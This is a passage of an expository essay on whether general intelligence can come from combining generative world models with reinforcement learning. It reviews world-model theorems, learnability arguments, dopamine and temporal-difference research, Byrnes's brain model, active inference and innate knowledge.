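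The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that their next action will achieve or miss. Richens and colleagues also prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. For example, it needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to open the door, but not whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. This exception corrects the more famous good regulator theorem of 1970, which states that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues explain that the "model" in that theorem may be a rule that takes the same action in every state.

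Doing fairly well on every goal is a very strict requirement, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that each failed completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model still shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

This result applies to both ways of combining a generative model with reinforcement learning, building a separate world model and training one network to act. In either case, a network able to handle varied goals that take many steps must contain the information a world model would have. But a general agent may not use its world model to plan, and having a world model does not guarantee that an agent is general. An office also breaks several of the result's conditions, because nobody sees its full state, its rules change, and a deleted file or an offended client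 may be gone for good.

### Extensions from 2026

Four papers from 2026 relax some of these conditions or show what happens without them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate, but the agent must still learn about its environment. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each a choice between two sequences, are enough for agents that do not randomize.

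In Cifuentes's extension to agents that cannot see the full state, the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Because there is no penalty for slowness, the agent can also act at random after its first choice and still do as well as possible. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

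Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes that an agent performs well on average, rather than on every goal, which is closer to how developers test real systems. He also shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment must remember differences between past events when those differences call for different bets about the future. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) concerns agents that are not told which task they face. They have to work it out from experience, so whatever they know about the task must be in their memory. In both papers, the tasks determine what the agent has to learn. Nayebi remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

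Of the extensions, *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to the gap between mathematics and office work. It proves that an imperfect agent that looks only at the current state and does not randomize cannot keep any single failure rate across all goals as the goals get longer. Small weaknesses compound, as errors do in a world model's forecasts. If an agent does a step 99% as well as possible and a goal requires that step 500 times, its success falls below 1% of the best possible.

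Lu and colleagues therefore measure the accuracy of an agent's model one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, they can show that its model of that transition is accurate, even if the model is inaccurate elsewhere. A system could thus model how proofs work very well but how a firm approves invoices poorly. It would then fail long office tasks at the approval step, much as web agents, in Lu and colleagues' example, can fail a whole purchase at the login page. The method is hard to use in practice because the tester must already know a transition's true probability to certify the agent's estimate of it.

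Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle many long tasks in the real world must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the parts of the world those tasks involve. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, they expect that the agent will have to keep learning during use, at a pace limited by how fast it can interact with its environment.

### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

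Learning a good enough model might be not just hard but infeasible. This is the conclusion of van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, within a given size limit, that satisfies

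Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in at most n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and A only has to do slightly better than that. The required margin, ε(n), may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

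Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning and prove it intractable by linking it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a computer receives examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method and most computer scientists believe none exists.

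Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, a perfect program almost certainly would not exist. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so no fast learning method exists.

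Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but goes wrong in a vast number of situations. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because combining the pieces would be intractable.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds a gap in this argument. The proof needs a learning method that works on any data a fast program could generate, but Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on data about people. It might learn human behaviour well and fail completely on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything learnable in principle, which computer scientists already knew.

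Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also imply that learning to recognise ImageNet images is intractable, but neural networks learned to do this years ago. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

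To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a reason why its particular structure makes it hard to learn. They might point out that people can carry out algorithms whose results are very hard to predict, such as encrypting a message. Guerzhoy replies that people do this with pen and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. The proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at some kinds of pattern. Convolutional networks, for example, suit natural images. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that nobody has proved human-like AI infeasible, not that it is feasible.

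His objection defeats the proof as it stands. Language models are also hard to reconcile with its conclusion. Writing is a human behaviour, and these models predict what a person will write next far better than chance, which is all that Dr. Ingenia has to achieve. A defender could answer that text is a narrow sample of behaviour, or that the difficulty appears only in more complex situations. But the argument would then rest on observations of where the models fail, rather than on the theorem alone.

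The hypothesis also doesn't require machines to copy people. Dr. Ingenia learns from examples of human behaviour, whereas an agent trained by reward can succeed by methods no person would use. Still, the theorem and AIXI both suggest that a feasible agent has to exploit the structure of its own environment, because coping with every computable world would take an impossible amount of computation.

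### Can reinforcement learning design its own learners?

Samuel Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, a reply to "Reward is enough", raises a different difficulty. People design reinforcement learning agents, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to design them too, by which Alexander means writing the code of a new agent, not updating itself through training. He asks whether reward could teach an agent to do this.

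He argues that supporters of the reward thesis cannot make their case one ability at a time. Once they show that an agent can learn chess, they must show that an agent can design an agent that learns chess, then that an agent can design that designer, and so on forever. This is a good objection to inferring general intelligence from a list of successes, but it does not show that reward fails at any step. Any other route to general intelligence would face the same endless demand.

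Alexander suggests stopping the regress by rewarding an agent directly for designing good agents. A "parent" agent must write the code of a "child" in exactly k keystrokes, along with a proof that the child will always produce an action rather than loop forever. The parent's reward is the child's score under a function f. Fixing the number of keystrokes prevents the parent from getting more reward by writing many simple children instead of a better one. If a 10-keystroke child scored 1 and a 100-keystroke child scored 2, a parent free to choose would use 100 keystrokes to write ten simple children and get 10 instead of 2.

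The result then depends on f. Legg and Hutter's measure would be a natural choice. Nobody can compute it exactly, but researchers have proposed approximations. Alexander complains that the reward thesis offers no measure of its own, so the meaning of a "sufficiently powerful" agent is unclear. A developer could use a set of benchmarks as f, but the parent might then learn to write children that do well only on those benchmarks. Alexander doubts that today's methods would produce dramatic results in such an environment, but he considers the question open.

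f also needs a lot of computation, because it must test how well each child learns. If training and testing one child took a day, 10,000 attempts would take 27 years on one machine, or a day on 10,000 machines if no attempt had to build on an earlier one.

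## Does the brain combine a generative model with reinforcement learning?

Brains cope with the real world using limited computation, so evidence that they combine prediction and reward would support the hypothesis. The most detailed evidence comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that changes the strength of connections between other neurons. For almost thirty years, the leading theory has been that these neurons signal the same error that Sutton's maze programs learned from.

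### Dopamine and the temporal difference error

Researchers call this quantity the temporal difference error. It is the reward, plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the current one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and a drop of juice, with a reward of 1, follows a second later. For simplicity, let γ be 1. Before learning, every value is 0. After learning, the light predicts the juice, so the value is 1 while the animal waits.

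| Event | r | γV(s′) | V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The light comes on, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| The expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that recordings from monkeys fit this pattern. A monkey got fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired just after the light instead. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing in the room signaled that the juice was due, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time.

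The theory also explains an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound that the experimenter later adds to the light. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. If animals just linked things that occur together, the rat would learn about the sound too.

The fit was imperfect even in 1997. Dopamine neurons also responded to new stimuli unrelated to reward, usually for only a few presentations. This looks more like the bonus Sutton added to Dyna for trying neglected actions. To reproduce the well-timed dip, Schultz and colleagues also had to assume that the brain represents each moment after the light separately, and they acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how it does this.

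Later experiments show that dopamine causes learning, which recordings alone cannot establish. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* summarizes evidence that stimulating dopamine neurons after an action can make an animal repeat it, and that inhibiting these neurons can make natural rewards lose their effect.

### Different neurons make different predictions

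In the simplest version of the theory, all dopamine neurons signal one error, based on one average prediction. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* by giving animals rewards drawn at random from seven sizes. They found each neuron's reversal point, the reward size at which its response changed from a dip in firing to a burst. If the neurons shared one prediction, their reversal points should have been the same. Instead, the reversal points differed substantially, and some neurons reversed between the two smallest rewards.

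Unequal learning rates could produce this spread. Suppose rewards of 2 and 6 are equally likely, and one cell's prediction moves three times as far after a positive error as after an equally large negative one. The prediction will settle at 5, where the two effects balance because 3 × (6 − 5) = 5 − 2. If negative errors count three times as much, it settles at 3. A mixture of optimistic and pessimistic cells therefore records how much the reward varies as well as its average of 4.

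In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in the striatum, the main target of the dopamine neurons. They trained thirsty mice to associate six odours with different amounts of water. Two odours predicted no water, two predicted 4 microlitres, and two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The mice licked as much in anticipation of the variable reward as of the fixed one, but the activity of their neurons differed between the two. In the 2024 preprint, which covers 13,997 neurons in 12 mice, two odours with the same distribution of rewards produced more similar activity than two odours with the same average reward but different spreads.

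Destroying the dopamine inputs to the striatum disorganized the information about spread, but the information about the average survived. This is hard to reconcile with the simple theory that the striatum learns the average from dopamine. One possible explanation is that the average also reaches the striatum from elsewhere, since neurons throughout the brain represent value.

Dopamine neurons also differ in how heavily they discount future rewards. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate four odours with water that came after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The faster a neuron's response shrinks as the delay grows, the more heavily it discounts the reward. Among the 50 neurons they analysed, the discount factor γ averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At the average γ, a reward 3.75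 seconds away is worth 11% of an immediate one. At 0.77, one standard deviation higher, it is worth 38%. A single neuron's response can't distinguish a small reward that is coming soon from a large one that is coming later, but the brain could do so by comparing neurons with different discount factors.

Masset and colleagues also recorded 90 neurons as mice travelled along a virtual track towards a reward. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the two estimates of the discount had a correlation of 0.45, so the discount seems to be partly a fixed property of the cell. But the neurons' discounts did not correlate with the discounting they inferred from the mice's licking, so their effect on behaviour is uncertain.

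Some dopamine signals do not concern reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether they heard mostly low or high tones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice moved, and this response did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than usual. The response shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound.

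Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that this dopamine signals an action prediction error, which we can write as 1 − p(a | s). If a mouse goes left after low tones 90% of the time, going left after a low tone produces an error of 0.1. Stimulating dopamine there made the mice more likely to repeat the same movement after the same sound. Nine mice that had lost this dopamine input learned more slowly and reached lower performance than five control mice.

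Pretraining adjusts a language model in a similar way, raising the score of the token that came next in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave it. The mouse in effect trains on its own past behaviour instead of text. This training signal does not depend on whether an action was good or bad, and in Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations it could not support learning from reward by itself. Combined with the reward error, it turned successful actions into stable habits.

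### A circuit that computes the error

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, investigated how the brain calculates the error. They let mice smell an odour and then, instead of giving them water, used light to activate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. After training, the odour alone triggered dopamine release, and dopamine dipped when the stimulation did not follow. These learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons, a class of striatal cells, had also begun to respond to the odour, as they should if they signal value.

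In a second experiment, Campbell and colleagues stimulated the D1 neurons of untrained mice directly, in seven patterns. The dopamine neurons fired when steady stimulation began, settled slightly below their normal rate while it continued and dipped when it stopped. The formula predicts these responses. If V jumps from 0 to 1, stays there and drops back to 0, with no reward and a γ of 0.9, the error is 0.9 at the start, −0.1 at each steady step and −1 at the end. A discount of 0.53 per second fitted the mice best, which is close to Masset and colleagues' average, although another group had estimated about 0.9.

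These mice had no training, so their circuit apparently did not have to learn how to subtract one value from the next. In mice trained with real water, silencing the same region made dopamine neurons respond much more strongly to predicted rewards but no more strongly to unpredicted ones, as expected if V(s) is missing from the formula.

*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports some reservations. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham would like to see the stimulation change the animals' choices, not just their facial movements. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton considers the study beautiful but notes that it is still unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth. Naoshige Uchida, whose team did the work, does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal difference errors, or even on dopamine.

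### Does dopamine look backwards?

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine signals events that have an important cause or effect, rather than reward prediction errors. In their model, known as ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the animal waits until something important happens and then looks back for its cause. It compares how often a cue came shortly before rewards with how often it came shortly before any given moment. Suppose a light came on shortly before 90% of juice deliveries. If it also came on shortly before 20% of all moments, the difference is 0.7 and the light is probably a cause. If it came on shortly before 90% of all moments, the difference is zero and the light is irrelevant.

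Jeong and colleagues tested the two theories by giving mice sugar water at random times. Nothing predicted when a drop would come, so the reward prediction error should not have grown with experience, but the dopamine response did grow.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* describes a second problem for the standard theory. The amount that mice learned from each pairing of a cue and a reward was proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse with six pairings an hour would therefore learn about as much in that hour as a mouse with sixty. In most versions of the theory, each pairing teaches the animal something, so the mouse with sixty should learn more. Supporters of the theory could let the learning rate depend on the interval, but they would then need to explain why it does.

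Other evidence supports temporal difference learning. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found in 2022 that, as mice learn, the dopamine response can move gradually backwards in time from the reward to the cue, as temporal difference learning predicts. Value spread backwards from the goal in Sutton's maze in the same way. Lechen Qian and colleagues then designed a test to distinguish between the theories. They added extra rewards to weaken a learned link between a cue and a reward, and found that the link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue preceded them. The researchers argued that this favours forward-looking prediction.

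*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls their conclusion premature. Animals often treat cues as equivalent when they lead to the same reward, so the mice may have learned that some cue always comes before a reward. Only unannounced rewards would undermine this lesson, so the same result could occur under ANCCR. Namboodiri also told Mesa that Campbell and colleagues' circuit does not totally rule out his model, because ANCCR also compares the current state's value with the previous one's.

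This dispute matters less for the hypothesis than for neuroscience, because an animal that used ANCCR would still be learning from reward, only with a different algorithm. But the difference could matter for machines. If mice really learn as much from six widely spaced experiences as from sixty closely spaced ones, the standard algorithm lacks something that makes animals efficient learners.

### Evidence for a predictive model

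An animal could learn that a light has a value of 1 without learning what follows it, so an animal with a value function need not have a generative model. Sensory preconditioning can reveal whether it has one. The experimenter first plays two neutral cues in order, such as a tone and then a click, then pairs the click with food, and finally plays the tone alone. Because the tone was never paired with food, a rat that had learned only values would not expect food after it, but a rat with a generative model could reason from the tone to the click to the food.

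Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats during such a task. In the final test, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected the inferred value, with support from the orbitofrontal cortex. In the first stage, before there was any reward, dopamine also tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues. Dopamine may therefore help to train both the value function and the model. The two kinds of learning also seem to interact in people. Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, found that dopamine helps people use a model to work out afterwards which choice led to a reward.

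Much of the other evidence that the cortex predicts comes from its responses to unexpected input. In 2012, Georg Keller and colleagues let mice run through a virtual corridor that moved past them as they ran. When the experimenters briefly froze the corridor while a mouse was running, some neurons in its visual cortex responded strongly, although nothing on the screen was moving. The neurons seemed to signal the difference between what the mouse saw and what its running should have made it see. In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard had built a neural network in which each layer predicted the activity of the layer below, and only the errors travelled upwards. After training on photographs of natural scenes, its units responded in some of the same ways as cells in the visual cortex.

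Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2022 that people's brains also predict words. They recorded from the cortex of nine patients while they listened to a podcast, and found activity related to the next word before the speaker had said it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neighbouring words are related and so activity caused by the current word also contains some information about the next one.

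These findings are good evidence that the cortex makes predictions, but they do not show that it learns a full probability distribution or that it learns mainly from prediction errors. The best evidence that people have a model that can generate new examples may be that we dream and can imagine scenes we have never seen.

The hippocampus, a region that the brain needs to form new memories of events, replays experience. Many of its cells fire when an animal is in a particular place. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported in 2013 that before rats set off for a remembered goal, these cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path to it, even when the combination of start and goal was new. Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues showed in 2012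 that rats learned a maze task less well when the researchers interrupted the bursts of activity in which replay occurs.

This looks like Dyna's imaginary practice. An essay in Asterisk describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program as partly a digital echo of hippocampal replay and dopamine-based learning, but that program replayed stored experiences and had no model with which to invent new ones. Pfeiffer and Foster's result is closer to planning, because a rat cannot replay a trip it has never made.

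### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has combined much of this evidence into one account of the brain. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026), which introduces his revised series, describes the brain as a model-based reinforcement learner of a kind that engineers have not yet invented. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reflexes.

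The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The cortex learns a model of the world by predicting what the senses will report.
2. Within the limits set by this model and the current situation, the cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to eat a salty cracker.
3. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, mostly in the striatum, predict how the steering subsystem will react. One may predict the taste of salt, another pain, and another whether the plan is good overall.
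4. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about the body, such as a shortage of salt, and produces a reward or a penalty.
5. A rewarded thought persists and can lead to action. The brain drops a penalized one and tries another.
6. What happens next corrects the Thought Assessors and shapes which thoughts the cortex will produce in future.

The third step is needed because genes can specify that salt is good for an animal that lacks it, but not which neurons will come to represent crackers, let alone a respected colleague. The Thought Assessors learn the connections between these neurons and innate drives during life, so simple drives can respond to complicated ideas.

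They also allow desires to change without any new experience of reward. In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water in the mouth, and they avoided it. The experimenters then made the rats severely short of salt. The rats rushed to the lever the next time they saw it, before they had tasted salt in their new condition. A value learned only by temporal difference errors would still have been negative. On Byrnes's account, the rats still predicted salt, but the steering subsystem now rewarded the prediction.

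Byrnes's account may also explain how people plan beyond the short horizons that Masset and colleagues measured. With a discount of 0.56 per second, a reward a minute away is worth almost nothing. But the idea "I'm getting lunch" can be active both when someone boards a bus and when they bite into a sandwich. If the brain attaches value to that idea, it doesn't have to pass the value back through every second of the journey.

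He also claims that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. He agrees with the McGill slides that a world model alone provides no goals. His example is MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model and plans with it. If its reward were always zero, it would keep producing random outputs forever.

The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes's theory, gives some evidence for the division. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory puts most of the innate machinery. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which fits the idea that the brain trains many assessors with different signals. However,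 the essay says the theory's details are far from validated, and that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects. Many evolutionary psychologists also reject the claim that the cortex starts from scratch, because they think it contains innate modules.

If Byrnes is right, the brain fits the general description in the hypothesis, but its reward is much more elaborate than a score for winning a game. His account supports the claim that general intelligence is possible this way, but not the claim that scaling today's language models will be enough, which he rejects.

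### Active inference

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, keeps the generative model but drops reward as a separate component. In his theory, active inference, an animal's model includes the observations it expects to make if it stays alive and well, such as a normal body temperature. When its observations don't match the model, the animal can change its beliefs or act to make the observations fit. For example, a person who feels cold can put on a coat to make the prediction of being warm come true.

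To choose between policies, the animal calculates the expected free energy of each one and prefers the lowest:

G(π) = −E[ln p(o)] − I(π)

Here p(o) is how strongly the animal prefers observation o, written as a probability. I(π) is the information the animal expects to gain about the world, and E is the average over the observations policy π might lead to.

Suppose a fox's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to finding a meal and 0.1 to finding none. A familiar bush has fruit 80% of the time, and the fox learns nothing new by checking it. The expected free energy of checking this bush is −(0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1) = 0.54. A new bush either always has fruit or never does, with equal probability. The same calculation gives 1.20 for the new bush, but one visit will show the fox which kind it is. Subtracting the value of that information, ln 2 or 0.69, leaves 0.51. This is lower than 0.54,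 so the fox tries the new bush even though it is less likely to find a meal there.

Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel demonstrated the approach in 2009 with a simulated car that had to climb a steep hill, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. They trained the car without rewards in an altered environment until it expected to end up at the goal. In the original environment, it acted to fulfil that expectation.

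Preferences in active inference are similar to reward. We can turn any reward function into preferences by making p(o) proportional to e raised to the power of the reward. The first term of the formula then ranks policies exactly as expected reward would. Friston's account of where preferences come from, that evolution supplies the basic ones, is also similar to Byrnes's. If active inference turned out to be right, we would mostly need to reword the hypothesis rather than replace it.

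### Which experiments could separate these views?

The clearest results so far are evidence against the idea that the brain learns only values. The salt-starved rats and the rats in the sensory preconditioning experiments both responded to something whose current value they had never experienced. Byrnes's and Friston's theories can both explain this because they include a model.

Deciding between reward and active inference is harder. Animals will give up some reward for information, as Friston predicts, but reinforcement learning can predict the same behaviour with a bonus for curiosity, as Sutton and Schmidhuber both suggested around 1990. A better test would measure how much reward animals give up. If Friston is right, the fox in the example should give up to 32 percentage points of its chance of a meal to settle a question with two equally likely answers, and up to 63 points for a question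 with four, because the answer contains twice as much information. A curiosity bonus could be any size, so it would favour Friston if animals consistently gave up reward in this proportion to the information they gained.

Dopamine offers another test, since Friston and his colleagues have proposed that it reflects an animal's confidence in its policies. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 2 and the other gives nothing, but the animal does not know which. A signal then shows it the right lever but also reduces the reward to 1. The expected reward is 1 before and after the signal, so the temporal difference error is zero. If dopamine tracks confidence, it should still rise, because the animal is now much surer of what to do.

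If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes claims, it should contribute almost nothing useful at birth, and whatever a newborn animal can do should depend on the brainstem and hypothalamus. Skilled behaviour at birth that required the cortex would be strong evidence against his claim.

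## What evolution, culture and imitation contribute

Even if brains combine prediction with reward, they may also depend on something else. In “Reward is enough”, Silver and his coauthors acknowledge one candidate, innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. They expect such knowledge to be limited, because it has to fit into the agent and useful prior knowledge is hard to construct. Much of what an animal needs to know also depends on where it lives. An early human, for example, might have faced polar bears in the Arctic or lions in Africa.

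People also learn from each other. The assumption that little else is essential to natural intelligence therefore depends on how much evolution and culture contribute and whether a machine can get the same things another way.

### What people bring to a new game

People learn new video games with far less practice than most reinforcement learning agents need. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of this advantage comes from what players already know. Forty people played a small game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Without instructions, they finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. When the researchers replaced the pictures with meaningless textures, another forty people took two minutes and 6,500 key presses. A reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus needed about 4 million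 actions for either version.

The main experiments used a larger game, in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and opens a door. The route to the door was the same in every version, and a different group of 120 people played each one.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
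| Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is textured, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Recognizing a key helps players work out what they should do. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. More general assumptions mattered even more, and players were slowest when they could no longer assume that distinct objects are worth investigating or that things that look alike behave alike. Physics mattered less. Turning the screen sideways, so that things fell across it, raised the average time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing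 the controls.

The 20-minute figure is probably too low for a typical person, because many players gave up. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing, and many players said they could finish only by memorizing the game.

The people who needed 3,000 key presses had been learning about objects since infancy, while the agent that needed 4 million actions had just started, so these figures don't compare two learning algorithms. If hiding every visual clue slowed people by the same factor of 11 in the small game, they would need about 33,000 key presses, and the agent's disadvantage would shrink from a factor of about 1,300 to about 120. This extrapolation is rough, because no agent of the time could solve the larger game, but it suggests that visual knowledge explains a good part of the human advantage, though not all of it. Players of the hardest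 version still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and they knew that games have goals.

The agent also started with some prior knowledge. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its convolutional network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns alike. Prior knowledge doesn't always help, though. In another simple game, with a princess in view and rewards hidden elsewhere, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

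These experiments do not show where the players' knowledge came from. Babies have some notion of objects by two months, start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognize individual objects quickly only at about 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the knowledge that appears earliest also helped players most. That might mean evolution supplies it, or just that babies learn the most useful things first.

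### How much knowledge fits in a genome?

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups fostered by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

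Natural selection favours such head starts. Suppose two species are equally capable as adults, but one has 98% of its adult ability at birth while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Learning is worth the delay if it makes adults more capable or if the environment changes too fast for evolution. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

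The genome cannot simply contain a finished brain, though. Zador estimates that a human brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. At two bits each, that is 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A list of the human brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and a list of those connections would need about 7 kilobytes.

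A large brain therefore has to grow from general rules, such as one that repeats the same small circuit across the cortex. Zador thinks this limit may be an advantage, because rules short enough to fit in a genome are more likely to work in new situations. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), a follow-up, reports that compressing the description of an artificial network into a small "genome" steers the network towards simple, reusable circuits. The rules can also prepare an animal to learn. Rat pups, for example, form a map of their surroundings in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, but what the map contains depends on where they go.

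We can't tell how much an animal knows at birth from the size of its genome. A genome of three quarters of a gigabyte could hold the text of several hundred books, but it has to describe the animal's body as well as any innate knowledge.

Byrnes objects that Zador treats the whole brain alike. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), he estimates that the learning subsystem, which starts out useless to the animal, makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Innate behaviour could come from the steering subsystem. For example, a circuit in the mouse brainstem detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away. Byrnes agrees that evolution supplies the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring, settings such as how fast each region learns, and the innate reward circuits. But he denies that evolution gives the cortex any ready-made knowledge,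 so he rejects comparing it to pretraining.

One of Byrnes's arguments is about granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways. An adult's cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes thinks it is largely random which nearby signals each cell receives, partly because the genome is too small to specify so many connections. If he is right, the cells that receive these combinations can't do anything useful with them until they have learned which ones matter.

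The obvious objection is that some facts about the world never change. Edges have been part of vision for as long as animals have had eyes, so evolution would be expected to favor a cortex with a head start in detecting them. Random wiring could explain why the cortex has no such head start, but Byrnes says that his direct evidence of randomness comes from fruit flies and that he is unsure about vertebrates. Observing babies does not easily settle the question, because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

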